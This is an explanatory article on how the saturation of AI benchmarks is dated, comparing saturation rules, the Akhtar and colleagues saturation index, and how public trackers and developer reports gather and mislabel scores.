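# Dating AI Benchmark Saturation from Public Trackers and Developer Reports

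## What a saturation timeline is made of

A saturation timeline is a list or chart of the dates on which artificial intelligence (AI) benchmarks stopped being useful tests of the strongest models, according to some rule. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming problems or jobs on a simulated computer, with a rule for scoring the answers. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, people commonly cited MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) in the early years of large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and its score is accuracy, the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

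Testers usually run a benchmark with a harness, which is software that feeds the tasks to a model, collects the answers and marks them. The harness is part of the setup, meaning everything besides the model that affects the score. The setup also includes the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts, the amount of text the model may produce while it works, any tools such as a calculator or a web search, and the service that hosts the model. Two testers with different setups can therefore report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, and both can have measured correctly.

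A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates frontier models, the strongest available at a given date, because their scores have reached its effective ceiling. This ceiling is the highest score an able and honest test-taker could get, and it is often below 100% because some answer keys contain mistakes. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how improving models approach it by mastering the easier tasks first. Once every frontier model answers a question correctly, the question adds the same point to every score and no longer helps tell the models apart. If the leading models all answer the same 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, only the other 50 can distinguish them.

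Researchers do not agree on a working definition of saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers use the word for near-human performance, for a fixed ceiling, and for the loss of statistically detectable differences between top models. The paper itself defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models score close to the ceiling and nobody can reliably tell them apart. It uses "stagnation" for cases where the models cluster well below the ceiling. If the five best models all score about 40% on a test, the test cannot rank them, but no model has solved it, and the next generation's scores may spread out again.

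There is some evidence that saturation reflects mastery of a skill. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, gave nine models, none of them closed-source, 100 examples from each of six datasets, in 24 variants that reworded the question, added noise or changed the randomness of the model's output. Models were most consistent on the tasks they did well, and performance explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. On IMDB, a test of whether film reviews are favourable, every model scored between 95% and 97% and gave the same answer in all 24 variants for 81% to 94% of the examples. However, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, describe models with superhuman benchmark scores that still failed on simple challenge examples, and attribute these failures to biases in the benchmarks that made the tasks artificially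 easy. The two findings can both hold, because giving a steady answer to a reworded question is a narrower achievement than coping with questions of a new kind.

### The elements of an entry

A timeline entry may be as short as a benchmark's name and a month, but it depends on a particular version of the benchmark, a rule for what counts as saturation, a model, a score, an evaluation setup, a source and a date.

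The version matters because benchmark makers correct questions, remove them or issue subsets, and people often use one name for all the resulting versions. MATH-500, for instance, is a subset of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The rule is the timeline maker's criterion for saturation. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counts a benchmark as saturated once any model has reached 80% accuracy. Other rules are harder to reconstruct. The *Benchmark saturation* page on the site LM Market Cap labels MMLU "Saturated" with a score of 94.0% but MATH-500 only "Weak" with 99.0%, so the label must depend on something besides the score.

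Each score in a saturation timeline needs a unit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025. This claim introduces a chart that shows each year's best score as a percentage of a human baseline. The same chapter gives raw scores of about 76% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 77% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in late 2025. The "close to 100%" figure is therefore most likely a percentage of human performance, and recording it as accuracy would show a saturation that those raw scores do not support.

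The date is also ambiguous, because a score has at least three: the day the model was released, the day someone ran the test and the day someone published the result. *AI capabilities over past year*, a table from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, lists the benchmark, the model, the company, the release date of the model version and the score, but not the setup or the day of the test. One row gives Anthropic's Claude 2 a score of 0.35 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with the date 11 July 2023. GPQA was not released until November 2023, so nobody outside the team that wrote it could have run the test on that date. The column is correctly labelled as the release date, but a reader who takes it for the date when people knew the score will be mistaken.

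An invented example shows how much the saturation date depends on each element. Suppose a university publishes a test of 400 accounting questions in January 2025. A timeline maker calls it saturated once any model scores 90%, takes the scores from the companies' own reports, and dates each score by the model's release. The companies let their models use a calculator. Model A comes out in March 2025 with 86%, model B in June with 91%, model C in November with 94%, and model D in February 2026 with 96%. The crossing date, when the best published score first meets the rule, is June 2025. Each row below changes only one choice.

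| Element changed | Effect | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Version: the university drops 20 questions with wrong answer keys, all of which had counted against model A | Model A now has 344 correct answers out of 380, or 90.5% | March 2025 |
| Rule: 95% in place of 90% | Only model D qualifies | February 2026 |
| Setup: no calculator | Model B gets 87%, model C 92% | November 2025 |
| Source: an outside laboratory repeats the test with the calculator | It measures 89% for model B and 93% for model C | November 2025 |
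| Date: publication of the score in place of release of the model | Model B's company published its results a month after launch | July 2025 |

The dates span eleven months, although the models are the same in every row. For the outside laboratory, a difference of eight questions on model B moves the date by five months.

Someone who makes a timeline without running tests can get scores from two main sources, trackers and developer reports. Trackers are public sites that gather scores for many models; some run the tests themselves, some copy results from elsewhere, and some do both. Developer reports are the launch posts, model cards, system cards and technical reports in which a company gives scores for its own model. These reports are plentiful but selective. Akhtar and colleagues counted 190 different benchmarks used in 61 such documents from January 2022 to November 2025. The companies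 also have an interest in the results, and Stanford HAI notes cases in which models did worse in independent tests than in their developers' reports. When a tracker's staff copy a score from a launch post, the tracker's entry and the company's claim are one piece of evidence.

### From a chart to a list of dates

The chart that made the idea popular appeared in 2021, when Kiela and colleagues introduced Dynabench, a platform on which people write new test questions to defeat current models. They wanted to show why fixed tests wear out. In 2023 Kiela and three co-authors published an update with newer benchmarks, Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, which sets out the arithmetic. For a result X, a human score H and a starting score S, the best baseline in the paper that introduced the benchmark, the plotted value is

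(X − H) / |S − H|

Every curve begins at −1, the starting score, and reaches human performance at 0. With a starting score of 60% and a human score of 90%, a model at 75% sits at −0.5. Saturation here means matching human performance, so its date depends on the human estimate as much as on the models. If the human score were 85%, the same results would reach 0 sooner.

The update also mixes test setups. After OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model could pick up a task from its prompt, researchers began testing models with a few worked examples or none. Contextual AI links slightly less steep curves to this change and to the arrival of much harder benchmarks, so part of the slope comes from how researchers tested the models.

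A few famous benchmarks may not be typical of the rest. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) looked across all of computer vision and language processing, using data from Papers With Code, then the largest collection of benchmark results. It included 3,765 benchmarks across 947 tasks, but only 1,935 of them, or 51%, had results at three or more points in time. The rest had too few to show when progress flattened.

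To sort the curves by shape, Ott and colleagues kept those with at least five record-setting results over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, about one benchmark in six. A clustering algorithm divided them into three groups: 460 curves grew steadily, 241 stayed flat for a long time and then rose in a burst, and 378 rose early and then levelled off. Ott and colleagues label the last group "saturation/stagnation". Its size is not a count of saturated benchmarks, because a curve levels off in the same way whether the benchmark has reached its ceiling, the technology has stalled, or researchers have lost interest and stopped submitting results.

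Ott and colleagues' measure of progress cannot settle the matter either. It expresses the gain from each new record as a share of the total gain from the first result to the best one so far. If a benchmark starts at 60% and its record rises to 75% and then to 80%, the two steps count as three quarters and one quarter of all progress. The scale ends at the best reported result, however far that is below the true ceiling. Ott and colleagues chose this measure because nobody had worked out realistic floors and ceilings for the great majority of benchmarks, and checking thousands by hand would have been impractical.

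They also estimated how much their source had missed. They read a sample of 365 of the 7,595 papers that introduced or cited 20 randomly chosen datasets, and found 14 that reported a new record. That implies about 291 record-setting papers in all, of which Papers With Code held 95, roughly a third. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 14 papers. Missing records push saturation dates later, because the first result to cross a threshold may be absent from the collection.

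Killed by LLM, a volunteer project on the code-sharing site GitHub, later replaced the curves with a list of dates. UMBC Center for AI's *Benchmarks that have been killed by LLM based systems* (2025) describes it as a record of public benchmarks that systems based on large language models have largely solved since 2018. "Killed" means that the benchmark no longer measures the frontier of what AI can do, though it may still be useful. Contributors supply the original and final scores, the first model to reach saturation, and the dates of creation and saturation, with links to evidence. The scores may come from a developer's report, the paper behind a successor benchmark or a third party. The list is easy to read and extend, but a single month can't record uncertainty about whether scores had reached a ceiling or only stopped rising.

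### Who relies on the dates

People usually cite saturation timelines to show that benchmarks now saturate faster than they used to, but the published estimates do not share a rule or a set of benchmarks, so they are not repeated measurements of the same quantity. In 2021 Kiela and colleagues wrote that models had once taken decades to pass estimates of human performance but now took a few years. *Dynatask* (2022) gives several years for older benchmarks such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and about a year for newer language tests. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) puts the cycle at months. Stanford HAI opens its chapter on technical performance with evaluations "saturated in months", but writes a few pages later that harder tests remain useful for "only a few years".

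People who never look at the underlying scores learn the dates from such statements. Contextual AI mentions an article in *Science* among the publications that used the 2021 chart to show that progress was accelerating. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* brought the later data to a general audience. It covers results from 1998 to 2023 and rescales the starting point to −100.

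Forecasters also draw conclusions about safety. An employee of METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, argued in a personal capacity in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) that by mid-2027, at the current rate of progress, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities. Developers often justify a release by pointing to difficult tasks that their model cannot do. Once a model can do nearly all the tasks in a test, the test no longer supports that argument. METR's own suite was already close to this point in early 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at over 80% of its tasks. The central estimate was that the model could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours, but the upper end of the confidence interval was 60 hours. This is better evidence than the post's screenshot of an Our World in Data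 chart, which is meant to show an ever faster pace but uses a dataset that stops in 2023.

Akhtar and colleagues observe that benchmark scores also inform decisions about deployment and regulation, where calling a benchmark "saturated" can support opposite conclusions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues take high scores on older tasks as a sign that models are ready for use on them. For a benchmark designer, the same scores are a reason to build a harder test. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* recommends new tests on which frontier models initially score between 0.1% and 10%, and considers a test useless from the start if the top model already scores 80% at launch.

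## Rules for calling a benchmark saturated

Timeline makers use several rules to decide when a benchmark became saturated. Some pick a fixed score, usually 80% or 90%, and some wait until a model matches a human score. Others compare the best model with the fifth-best and look for a gap that is small or could be due to chance. A benchmark's owner or a leading user can also announce that the test has stopped being useful.

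The invented accounting test from the previous section shows how much the resulting dates can differ. It has 400 questions, and models A to D scored 86%, 91%, 94% and 96% between March 2025 and February 2026. Suppose four more models follow in 2026: E with 95% in March, F with 94% in April, G with 93% in May and H with 94% in July. Practising accountants average 93%, and in September the university withdraws the test.

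| Rule | Saturation date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Any model scores 80% | March 2025 | Model A scores 86% |
| Any model scores 90% | June 2025 | Model B scores 91% |
| Any model matches the accountants | November 2025 | Model C scores 94% |
| Chance could explain the gap between best and fifth-best (95% level) | May 2026 | The gap falls to 3 points, and chance can explain about 3.2 |
| The gap between best and fifth-best is at most 2 points | July 2026 | The top five now score between 94% and 96% |
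| The owner withdraws the test | September 2026 | The university makes an announcement |

The earliest and latest dates are eighteen months apart. The rules also differ in whether a later result can undo a date. If a new model scored 99% in October 2026, the gap between the best and fifth-best models would widen to five points, and the test would again separate the leader from the rest. The May and July dates would then mark only temporary saturation, but the month in which a model first scored 90% would stay the same.

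A fixed score is the easiest rule to apply because it requires only a record of the best results. However, the highest achievable score can vary between benchmarks, so the same score can leave more room for improvement on one than on another. A fixed score also doesn't show whether the leading models still differ. Model A met the 80% rule when it had no competitors, and the best score then rose by another ten points, or 40 questions.

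Human parity has a similar weakness. Akhtar and colleagues decline to use it because human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured, and because a benchmark can still rank models that all score above humans. In the example, models C and D both outscore the accountants, but D answers eight more questions correctly than C.

### Gaps, labels and declarations

LMMarketCap's *Benchmark Saturation Tracker* uses a gap rule. The site rates how well each benchmark still separates frontier models, starting from the gap between the best and fifth-best scores. It multiplies the rating by 0.5 if the best score is within 5% of the maximum, and by 0.4 if its staff have flagged the benchmark as saturated. The site labels MMLU "Saturated" but MATH-500 only "Weak", even though MATH-500 has a higher best score, because the staff have flagged MMLU but not MATH-500.

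Fifteen of the site's benchmarks have percentage scores, and the number that count as saturated depends heavily on the rule. Thirteen have a best score of at least 80%, and twelve of at least 90%. Eight have a top-five gap below two points. The staff have flagged five as saturated, including HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, which has a gap of three points. GPQA Diamond has the smallest gap, 0.7 points, but no flag. Staff who set flags by hand can consider things that a formula misses, but nobody outside the site can work out when a flag should have changed.

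Declarations raise a different problem, because people retire benchmarks for reasons other than high scores. OpenAI has announced that it no longer evaluates models on SWE-bench Verified. Akhtar and colleagues cite this as a case in which scores levelled off because many of the tasks that models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions. LMMarketCap still recommends the benchmark for comparing coding ability, and its figures show a top-five gap of 7.4 points. Citations can also get the date of a declaration wrong. The reference list of Akhtar and colleagues gives 2024 for OpenAI's announcement, which appeared in February 2026.

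Developers sometimes stop reporting a benchmark. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU or MATH-500 scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, although Indian models show their strongest results on these two tests. The paper warns against treating the omission as proof of saturation, since a developer may leave out a benchmark because of cost or the way it wants to present its model. An omission also has no clear date, because it becomes visible only after several reports in a row have left the benchmark out.

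The Indian models also show that saturation is relative to a group of models. A test that no longer ranks the leaders may still rank systems with lower scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, notes that a saturated benchmark can still serve as a coarse filter. The survey accepts as evidence of saturation only a narrowing of scores within a dated group of models tested under a stated procedure, and it does not try to reconstruct when one benchmark replaced another.

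### How the saturation index works

Akhtar and colleagues wanted a rule that anyone could apply to a public leaderboard without knowing the human score or the true ceiling. Their saturation index, S, runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value means the leading models are harder to tell apart. The calculation has five steps.

1. Take the five highest scores on the leaderboard and write them as fractions. The best is s1 and the fifth-best is s5.
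2. Replace the number of questions, n, with a smaller "effective" number, n_eff = n^0.5, which is the square root of n.
3. Estimate the standard error of both scores, which is the typical size of the error that comes from having only a limited set of questions: SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / n_eff). Combine the two into the standard error of the difference: SE_diff = √(SE(s1)² + SE(s5)²).
4. Divide the gap by this error: R = (s1 − s5) / SE_diff.
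5. Convert the result into the index: S = exp(−R²).

If the best and fifth-best models have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the error, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues sort values of S into five bins: very low (below 0.01), low (from 0.01 to 0.3), moderate (from 0.3 to 0.7), high (from 0.7 to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above).

On a 198-question test, the size of GPQA Diamond, a best score of 94% and a fifth-best score of 91% differ by about six questions. The square root of 198 is about 14, so the formula gives the errors expected from a 14-question test: 6.3 points for the best score, 7.6 for the fifth-best and 9.9 for the difference. R is therefore 3 / 9.9, or about 0.30, and S is about 0.91, which puts the benchmark in the "very high" bin.

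The exponent of 0.5 in step 2 has a large effect on this result. With an exponent of 1, n_eff is the real number of questions and step 3 becomes the textbook formula. The error of the difference shrinks to 2.6 points, R rises to 1.14 and S drops to about 0.28, so the same scores now put the benchmark in the "low" bin. Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 as the default to stop the number of questions from dominating the index. That is a reasonable aim, but it does not justify 0.5 over, say, 0.7.

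Moving the exponent from 0.5 to 1 raises S to the power of √n, so it affects long tests most. The next table shows the effect on five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues present as case studies. LiveBench is a mixed test with regularly updated questions, LiveCodeBench tests programming, TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level academic questions. The values for the exponent 0.5 are theirs, and those for the exponent 1 follow from their published figures.

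| Benchmark | Questions | Top-five gap (points) | S with exponent 0.5 | S with exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.90 | 0.77 (high) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.70 | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.40 | 0.22 (low) | below 0.001 (very low) |

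The five benchmarks stay in the same order, but each moves to a different bin. Another pair could swap places, because the change lowers S more for the longer test. A saturation date also needs a cut-off value of S, and the month a benchmark crosses any such value depends on a setting the analyst has to choose.

### What the study found

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks. They chose most of them because at least five developer reports had used them, and added others to cover, for example, more languages. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, including age, size and format. S was at least 0.9 for 14 of the 60 benchmarks and at least 0.7 for 29, which is the basis of the claim that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated. The sample consists mainly of tests that companies use often, so it is weak evidence about the thousands of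 less popular ones. The count also depends on the exponent. Of the three benchmarks in the table with S above 0.7, only LiveBench stays above 0.7 when the exponent is 1.

The study mainly sought to find which properties go with saturation. Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors in a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each property while holding the others fixed. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a modest difference that isn't statistically significant by the usual standards. Older benchmarks have had more time to influence how developers train their models, which could explain the difference, but Akhtar and colleagues point out that they cannot identify the cause from their data.

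Benchmarks with more questions had lower values of S, partly because the number of questions appears in the formula for S. A larger test therefore gets a lower value than a smaller one even if the models' scores are the same on both. With scores of 94% and 91%, S is 0.91 for 198 questions and 0.52 for 10,000. The regression accounts for 88% of the variation in S, but this close fit is less impressive for the same reason. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that designers should write larger tests. The advice is sound because larger tests measure small differences more precisely, but it doesn't depend on the survey of 60 benchmarks.

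Other supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Multilingual benchmarks were saturated less often than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were saturated no less often than multiple-choice ones. After adjusting for age, the researchers found no significant association between a benchmark's number of citations and saturation.

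The most widely repeated finding concerns private test sets, whose questions the owner keeps secret so that developers cannot train on them. Akhtar and colleagues found similar values of S for public and private benchmarks, and in their conference slides they list the protective effect of private sets among the myths that their study refutes. That conclusion is too strong, because only eight of the 60 benchmarks were private, and a sample this small could easily miss a substantial benefit. If four of the eight were saturated, for example, the true rate among private benchmarks could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%. The comparison also tests only whether secrecy keeps models' scores apart. Secrecy might prevent developers from inflating scores by training on the questions and still not keep scores apart, since models can improve without such training and end up with similar scores.

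The underlying records contain some errors. One table lists GPQA Diamond with 564 questions, although it has 198. Its top five scores range from 82.9% to 87.7%, so S is 0.80 with the wrong question count and 0.88 with the right one, and the benchmark stays in the "high" bin either way. Another entry dates MATH-500 to March 2021, when the full MATH benchmark appeared, although the subset came later. The paper's two lists of its 60 benchmarks also differ in two entries, with MBPP and VizWiz in one and GLUE and FrontierMath in the other. None of these errors is large enough to overturn the main results, but a wrong release date directly affects the comparison by age.

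### Saturation or stagnation

The study distinguishes saturation from stagnation only by how close scores are to the ceiling, but S contains no information about the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far instead, so the best model is always at the ceiling by definition. The 29 benchmarks may therefore include stagnant ones.

LiveBench was probably one of these. It had the highest S of the five case studies, 0.99, at a score of about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe the result as stagnation. LMMarketCap now lists a best LiveBench score of 84.4%, so 79% was not the limit unless the updated questions were easier. GPQA Diamond had an S in the "high" range when its best score was 87.7%, and LMMarketCap now lists 94.3%. Some of that increase may come from differences in how people ran the test, but anyone using S above 0.7 as the rule would have recorded a saturation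 date while scores still had several points to rise.

For the same gap between top scores, the formula even gives a slightly higher S to benchmarks that have stalled mid-scale than to those near 100%. This is because the term s(1 − s), and with it the estimated error, is largest at a score of 50% and shrinks towards 100%. A 500-question test with top scores of 41% and 40% has an S above 0.99, while MATH-500, with the same one-point gap at 99%, has an S of only 0.92.

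The index is easy to overinterpret. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) used it to look for evidence that some kinds of task have a ceiling that no model can pass. The paper defines this ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve. The ceiling is 100% for an arithmetic problem, which completely determines its answer, but lower for a request for a poem, because much depends on the reader's taste and no amount of training can supply what the request leaves open. In a comparison of benchmarks by type, the mathematics tests with high S had nearly perfect top scores. Most writing tests had top scores well below the maximum, though all but one had high S. Majumdar takes this as a sign that scores on the writing tests have reached a lower ceiling.

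This may be right for writing, where his theory gives a reason to expect a lower limit. But scores would show the same pattern if the models all lacked the same technical advance. Akhtar and colleagues' slides give ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, as an example of stagnation that a breakthrough can end. A snapshot of scores cannot distinguish the two explanations. Someone has to estimate the ceiling independently, for instance by checking the answer key, or wait to see whether scores start rising again.

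### Errors that the index leaves out

The error in step 3 covers sampling noise, the luck of which questions were asked, but not differences in setup. Suppose the best model's developer let it think for much longer than an outside tester let the fifth-best model think. The gap between their scores would then partly reflect thinking time, and adding questions would not correct it. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n, which makes the error larger and so leaves some room for such differences. But that extra room depends on the number of questions in the test, which does not determine how much a different prompt or tool changes the scores.

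The sampling error is only approximate because the formula treats the two scores as independent. The models answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same hard ones, so the formula usually overstates the uncertainty in the difference between their scores. Anyone with each model's result on every question could calculate that uncertainty directly, but public leaderboards often give only totals.

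The names of the bins can also mislead. Akhtar and colleagues treat two models as statistically similar if R is below 1.96, the usual limit for 95% confidence, which corresponds to an S of about 0.02. By this test, every benchmark in the "moderate", "high" and "very high" bins fails to separate its top models, and so do most of those in the "low" bin, which extends up to an S of 0.3. Humanity's Last Exam is one of these, with an R of 1.23, yet Akhtar and colleagues write that it "retains strong discriminative power". They also say that the 6.7-point gap on TruthfulQA exceeds the uncertainty, but their table gives an error of 8.6 points.

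In both cases the conclusion is more reasonable than the calculation behind it. With the ordinary error formula, the gap is almost nine times the standard error on Humanity's Last Exam and about four times on TruthfulQA, too large for sampling noise to explain. The shrunken n makes the models look more alike than they are, and the generous bins partly offset this. It would be clearer to report R with the real number of questions, along with the best score and any available estimate of the ceiling.

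Akhtar and colleagues anticipate several of these objections. They use the best score as a stand-in for the ceiling because, they argue, nobody has reliable ceilings for most benchmarks, and they say that tight clusters at low scores do not mean that models have solved the task. They describe saturation as a matter of degree, which is a more cautious reading of S than a count of saturated benchmarks. They also concede that the error formula suits only accuracy-like scores, so ratings by another model, for example, need a different calculation. Their sample nevertheless includes Arena-Hard, which a model judges.

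Akhtar and colleagues' replies are weakest on the scores themselves. A benchmark may have several leaderboards, with different setups and different gaps in coverage, and many are out of date. The researchers preferred leaderboards that were prominent, recent and verified, but they acknowledge that inconsistencies remain. In the slides, they propose a version of the index that would track saturation as it happens, and they say the main obstacle is its dependence on the quality of leaderboard data.

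## How public trackers gather their scores

A tracker can run a test itself, accept submitted results, or copy published scores. Its method determines how much anyone has checked a score and how much of the test setup is recorded with it. Readers can easily miss these differences because the scores all appear in the same kind of table.

### Trackers that run the tests

Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, including GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. It documents its prompts and uses each model's default temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. On GPQA Diamond, it tests most models 16 times and publishes the average with a standard error. For most of these benchmarks, anyone can open a log of the questions, replies and marking, which can help explain odd scores. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing,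 because Epoch AI's software gives no credit for answers in the wrong format.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, does the same for many benchmarks. Its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* uses 2,158 of the exam's 2,500 questions, leaving out those with images so that it can compare all models on the same set. Each model gets one attempt per question, and another language model checks the answer against the key. The leaderboard also records each model's cost, time and amount of text produced. In August 2026 the best score was 55.5%, for "Claude Fable 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Opus 4.8 Fallback)". "Opus 4.8 Fallback" means that this older model replaced Fable 5 on some questions, apparently those Fable 5 refused to answer, so a record of only the model's name and score is incomplete.

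ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, publishes verified results with a date and an effort level, which sets how long the model may think. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives scores at two levels, "High" and "Max", but has no "Max" score for ARC-AGI-3, the newest set, because the testing window was too short. The model's 30.16% at "High" may therefore be lower than it could have achieved.

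Trackers that run their own tests need access to the models. Epoch AI does not report its own benchmark results for models it cannot run, such as those a company uses only internally. A developer can publish a score for such a model straight away, so a timeline built from independent tests will tend to give later dates than one built from developer reports.

### Submitted and copied scores

Some benchmark owners let outside teams submit results. Many entries on the leaderboard for SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the SWE-bench programming test, combine a model with a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, instructions and memory so it can act as an agent. Stanford HAI's chart of the February 2026 leaderboard shows Claude 4 Sonnet at 56.7%, 58.3% and 60.3% in three scaffolds. A tracker that kept only the model's name would have three scores for it and no explanation of why they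 differ. For SWE-bench Verified, Stanford HAI included only results from one common scaffold, which makes the models easier to compare but can leave out the best result submitted.

Papers With Code gathered published scores on a much larger scale. CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026) describes it as a wiki that linked papers to their code and ranked results by task, dataset and metric. Those labels don't include the setup, so readers had to look for it in the paper or the code. Meta, which owned the site, closed it on 24 or 25 July 2025, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*. The web address now leads to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

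The old scores are still available, as Coursera's *Papers With Code* confirms, but only in a frozen archive. Every curve drawn from it ends by July 2025, so a benchmark that was unsolved by then will still look unsolved even if a model solves it later. Some timelines cite the live leaderboards, and the pages that supported their dates are gone.

CodeSOTA is presented as a successor, but its list of saturated benchmarks needs careful reading. *Saturated & Legacy Benchmarks* uses the label for benchmarks whose best score has not improved significantly in two years or more. However, six of the 17 entries carry a note that researchers have abandoned the benchmark or stopped evaluating on it, so those scores may have stopped rising without any model coming near the ceiling. Only five entries have a date of last update. The list also files CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news articles used to test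 summarization, under recognizing text in images. Even a correct entry leaves the date of saturation unclear, since it could be the date of the last improvement or two years later.

LMMarketCap fetches scores every six hours from two public leaderboards and from companies' reports, and leaves out benchmarks with fewer than five scored models. The time of the last fetch does not show when anyone ran a test, and the site's comments on the benchmarks lag behind the scores. In late November 2026, the site listed a best score of 59.0% on Humanity's Last Exam beside a comment that top models fail 60–65% of the questions, and 84.4% on LiveBench beside a comment that top models score below 70%.

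The saturation flags, which the site's staff set by hand, are not consistent either. LMMarketCap justifies its five flags on the grounds that several frontier models score at or above the human baseline on each test. But the same is true of GPQA Diamond, which has no flag. Its best score on the site is 94.3%, and Stanford HAI puts human experts at 81.2%.

R0bk is unusually open about the limits of *Killed by LLM*, a volunteer list of retired benchmarks, calling it a best-effort attempt and warning that attributions, dates and scores are hard to establish. R0bk cites the MATH benchmark scores for Qwen-2.5-72B-instruct, which were 83.1 from its developer, 79.0 from Stanford's HELM project and 38.7 from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The last score covers only the hardest level of problems, so part of the gap comes from comparing different sets of questions.

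When sources disagree, R0bk prefers the developer's own report, then the paper behind a successor benchmark, then a third party. This policy is consistent, but it produces earlier saturation dates if developers report higher scores than outside testers. With a threshold of 80%, Qwen's score would count as saturation under R0bk's policy, while HELM's would not.

### Trackers that mix their sources

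Epoch AI also publishes results from tests it did not run. It takes them from official leaderboards where possible, relies on the benchmarks' creators to verify submissions, and links each score to its source. It says it knows less about how these tests were run than about its own.

Epoch AI's composite index, which combines many scores into a single scale, uses 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs 13 of them itself, takes scores for 32 from external leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for the other 14. Those 14 include MMLU, HellaSwag, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge and GSM8K (a set of grade-school mathematics problems), four of the five benchmarks that LMMarketCap flags as saturated. Even a tracker that runs its own tests therefore uses developers' figures for some of the benchmarks that people most readily call saturated.

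Epoch AI is confident that its own runs are accurate, but it warns that the scores may not hold under other conditions. Models may have seen the questions during training, and small changes to a prompt can change a score significantly. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas Epoch AI measured 55%, with an uncertainty of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but could not identify the exact cause, because testers often do not publish their prompt and temperature.

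### How a score loses its setup

A score from April 2026 shows how this information gets lost. Anthropic had tested Claude Mythos Preview, a limited-release model, on Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on the evaluation, gives 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The tools included web search and code execution, and the model could process up to 3 million tokens (word fragments). Anthropic blocked web pages known to discuss the exam. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers and checked whether Mythos Preview had found any of them online.

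AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the higher score with the date 7 April, the label "With tools" and a note that the developer reported it. It omits the token limit, the blocked pages and the model that graded the answers. LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* ranks Mythos Preview first with 0.647 and includes a timeline of progress on the exam, but its ranking does not mention tools. A reader could easily mistake 64.7% for the model's score without tools, which is about eight points lower.

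The label can disappear even sooner. AI Stats gives 53.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and leaves the information field blank, and LLM Stats once ranked the model first with the same number. Kami Labs' *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks* puts Opus 4.6 at 40% without tools, so the 53.1% almost certainly comes from a run with tools. Wizwand's *Expert-level Reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam 2,158 text-only* also lists 53.1%, but as an average of three attempts on the text-only questions. That may be a separate result that happens to match, or a copy in the wrong place.

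Timelines can also fail to record which version of a benchmark produced a score. Zero Shot Press' *The Benchmark Revolution* lists top scores on SWE-bench Verified, starting with 2.7% for GPT-4 in January 2024, but OpenAI did not release SWE-bench Verified until August of that year. The scores dated before then must therefore come from other versions of SWE-bench or from tests run later, and part of the rise in the table may reflect a change in the questions.

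### Humanity's Last Exam in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, a reader could find at least three answers for the best score on Humanity's Last Exam. A September copy of Wikipedia's article on the exam listed 61.4% as the best text-only score. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, from the same month, listed 65.0% for a rival's model with tools. A news article of 19 November reported 46.9% as the best score without tools.

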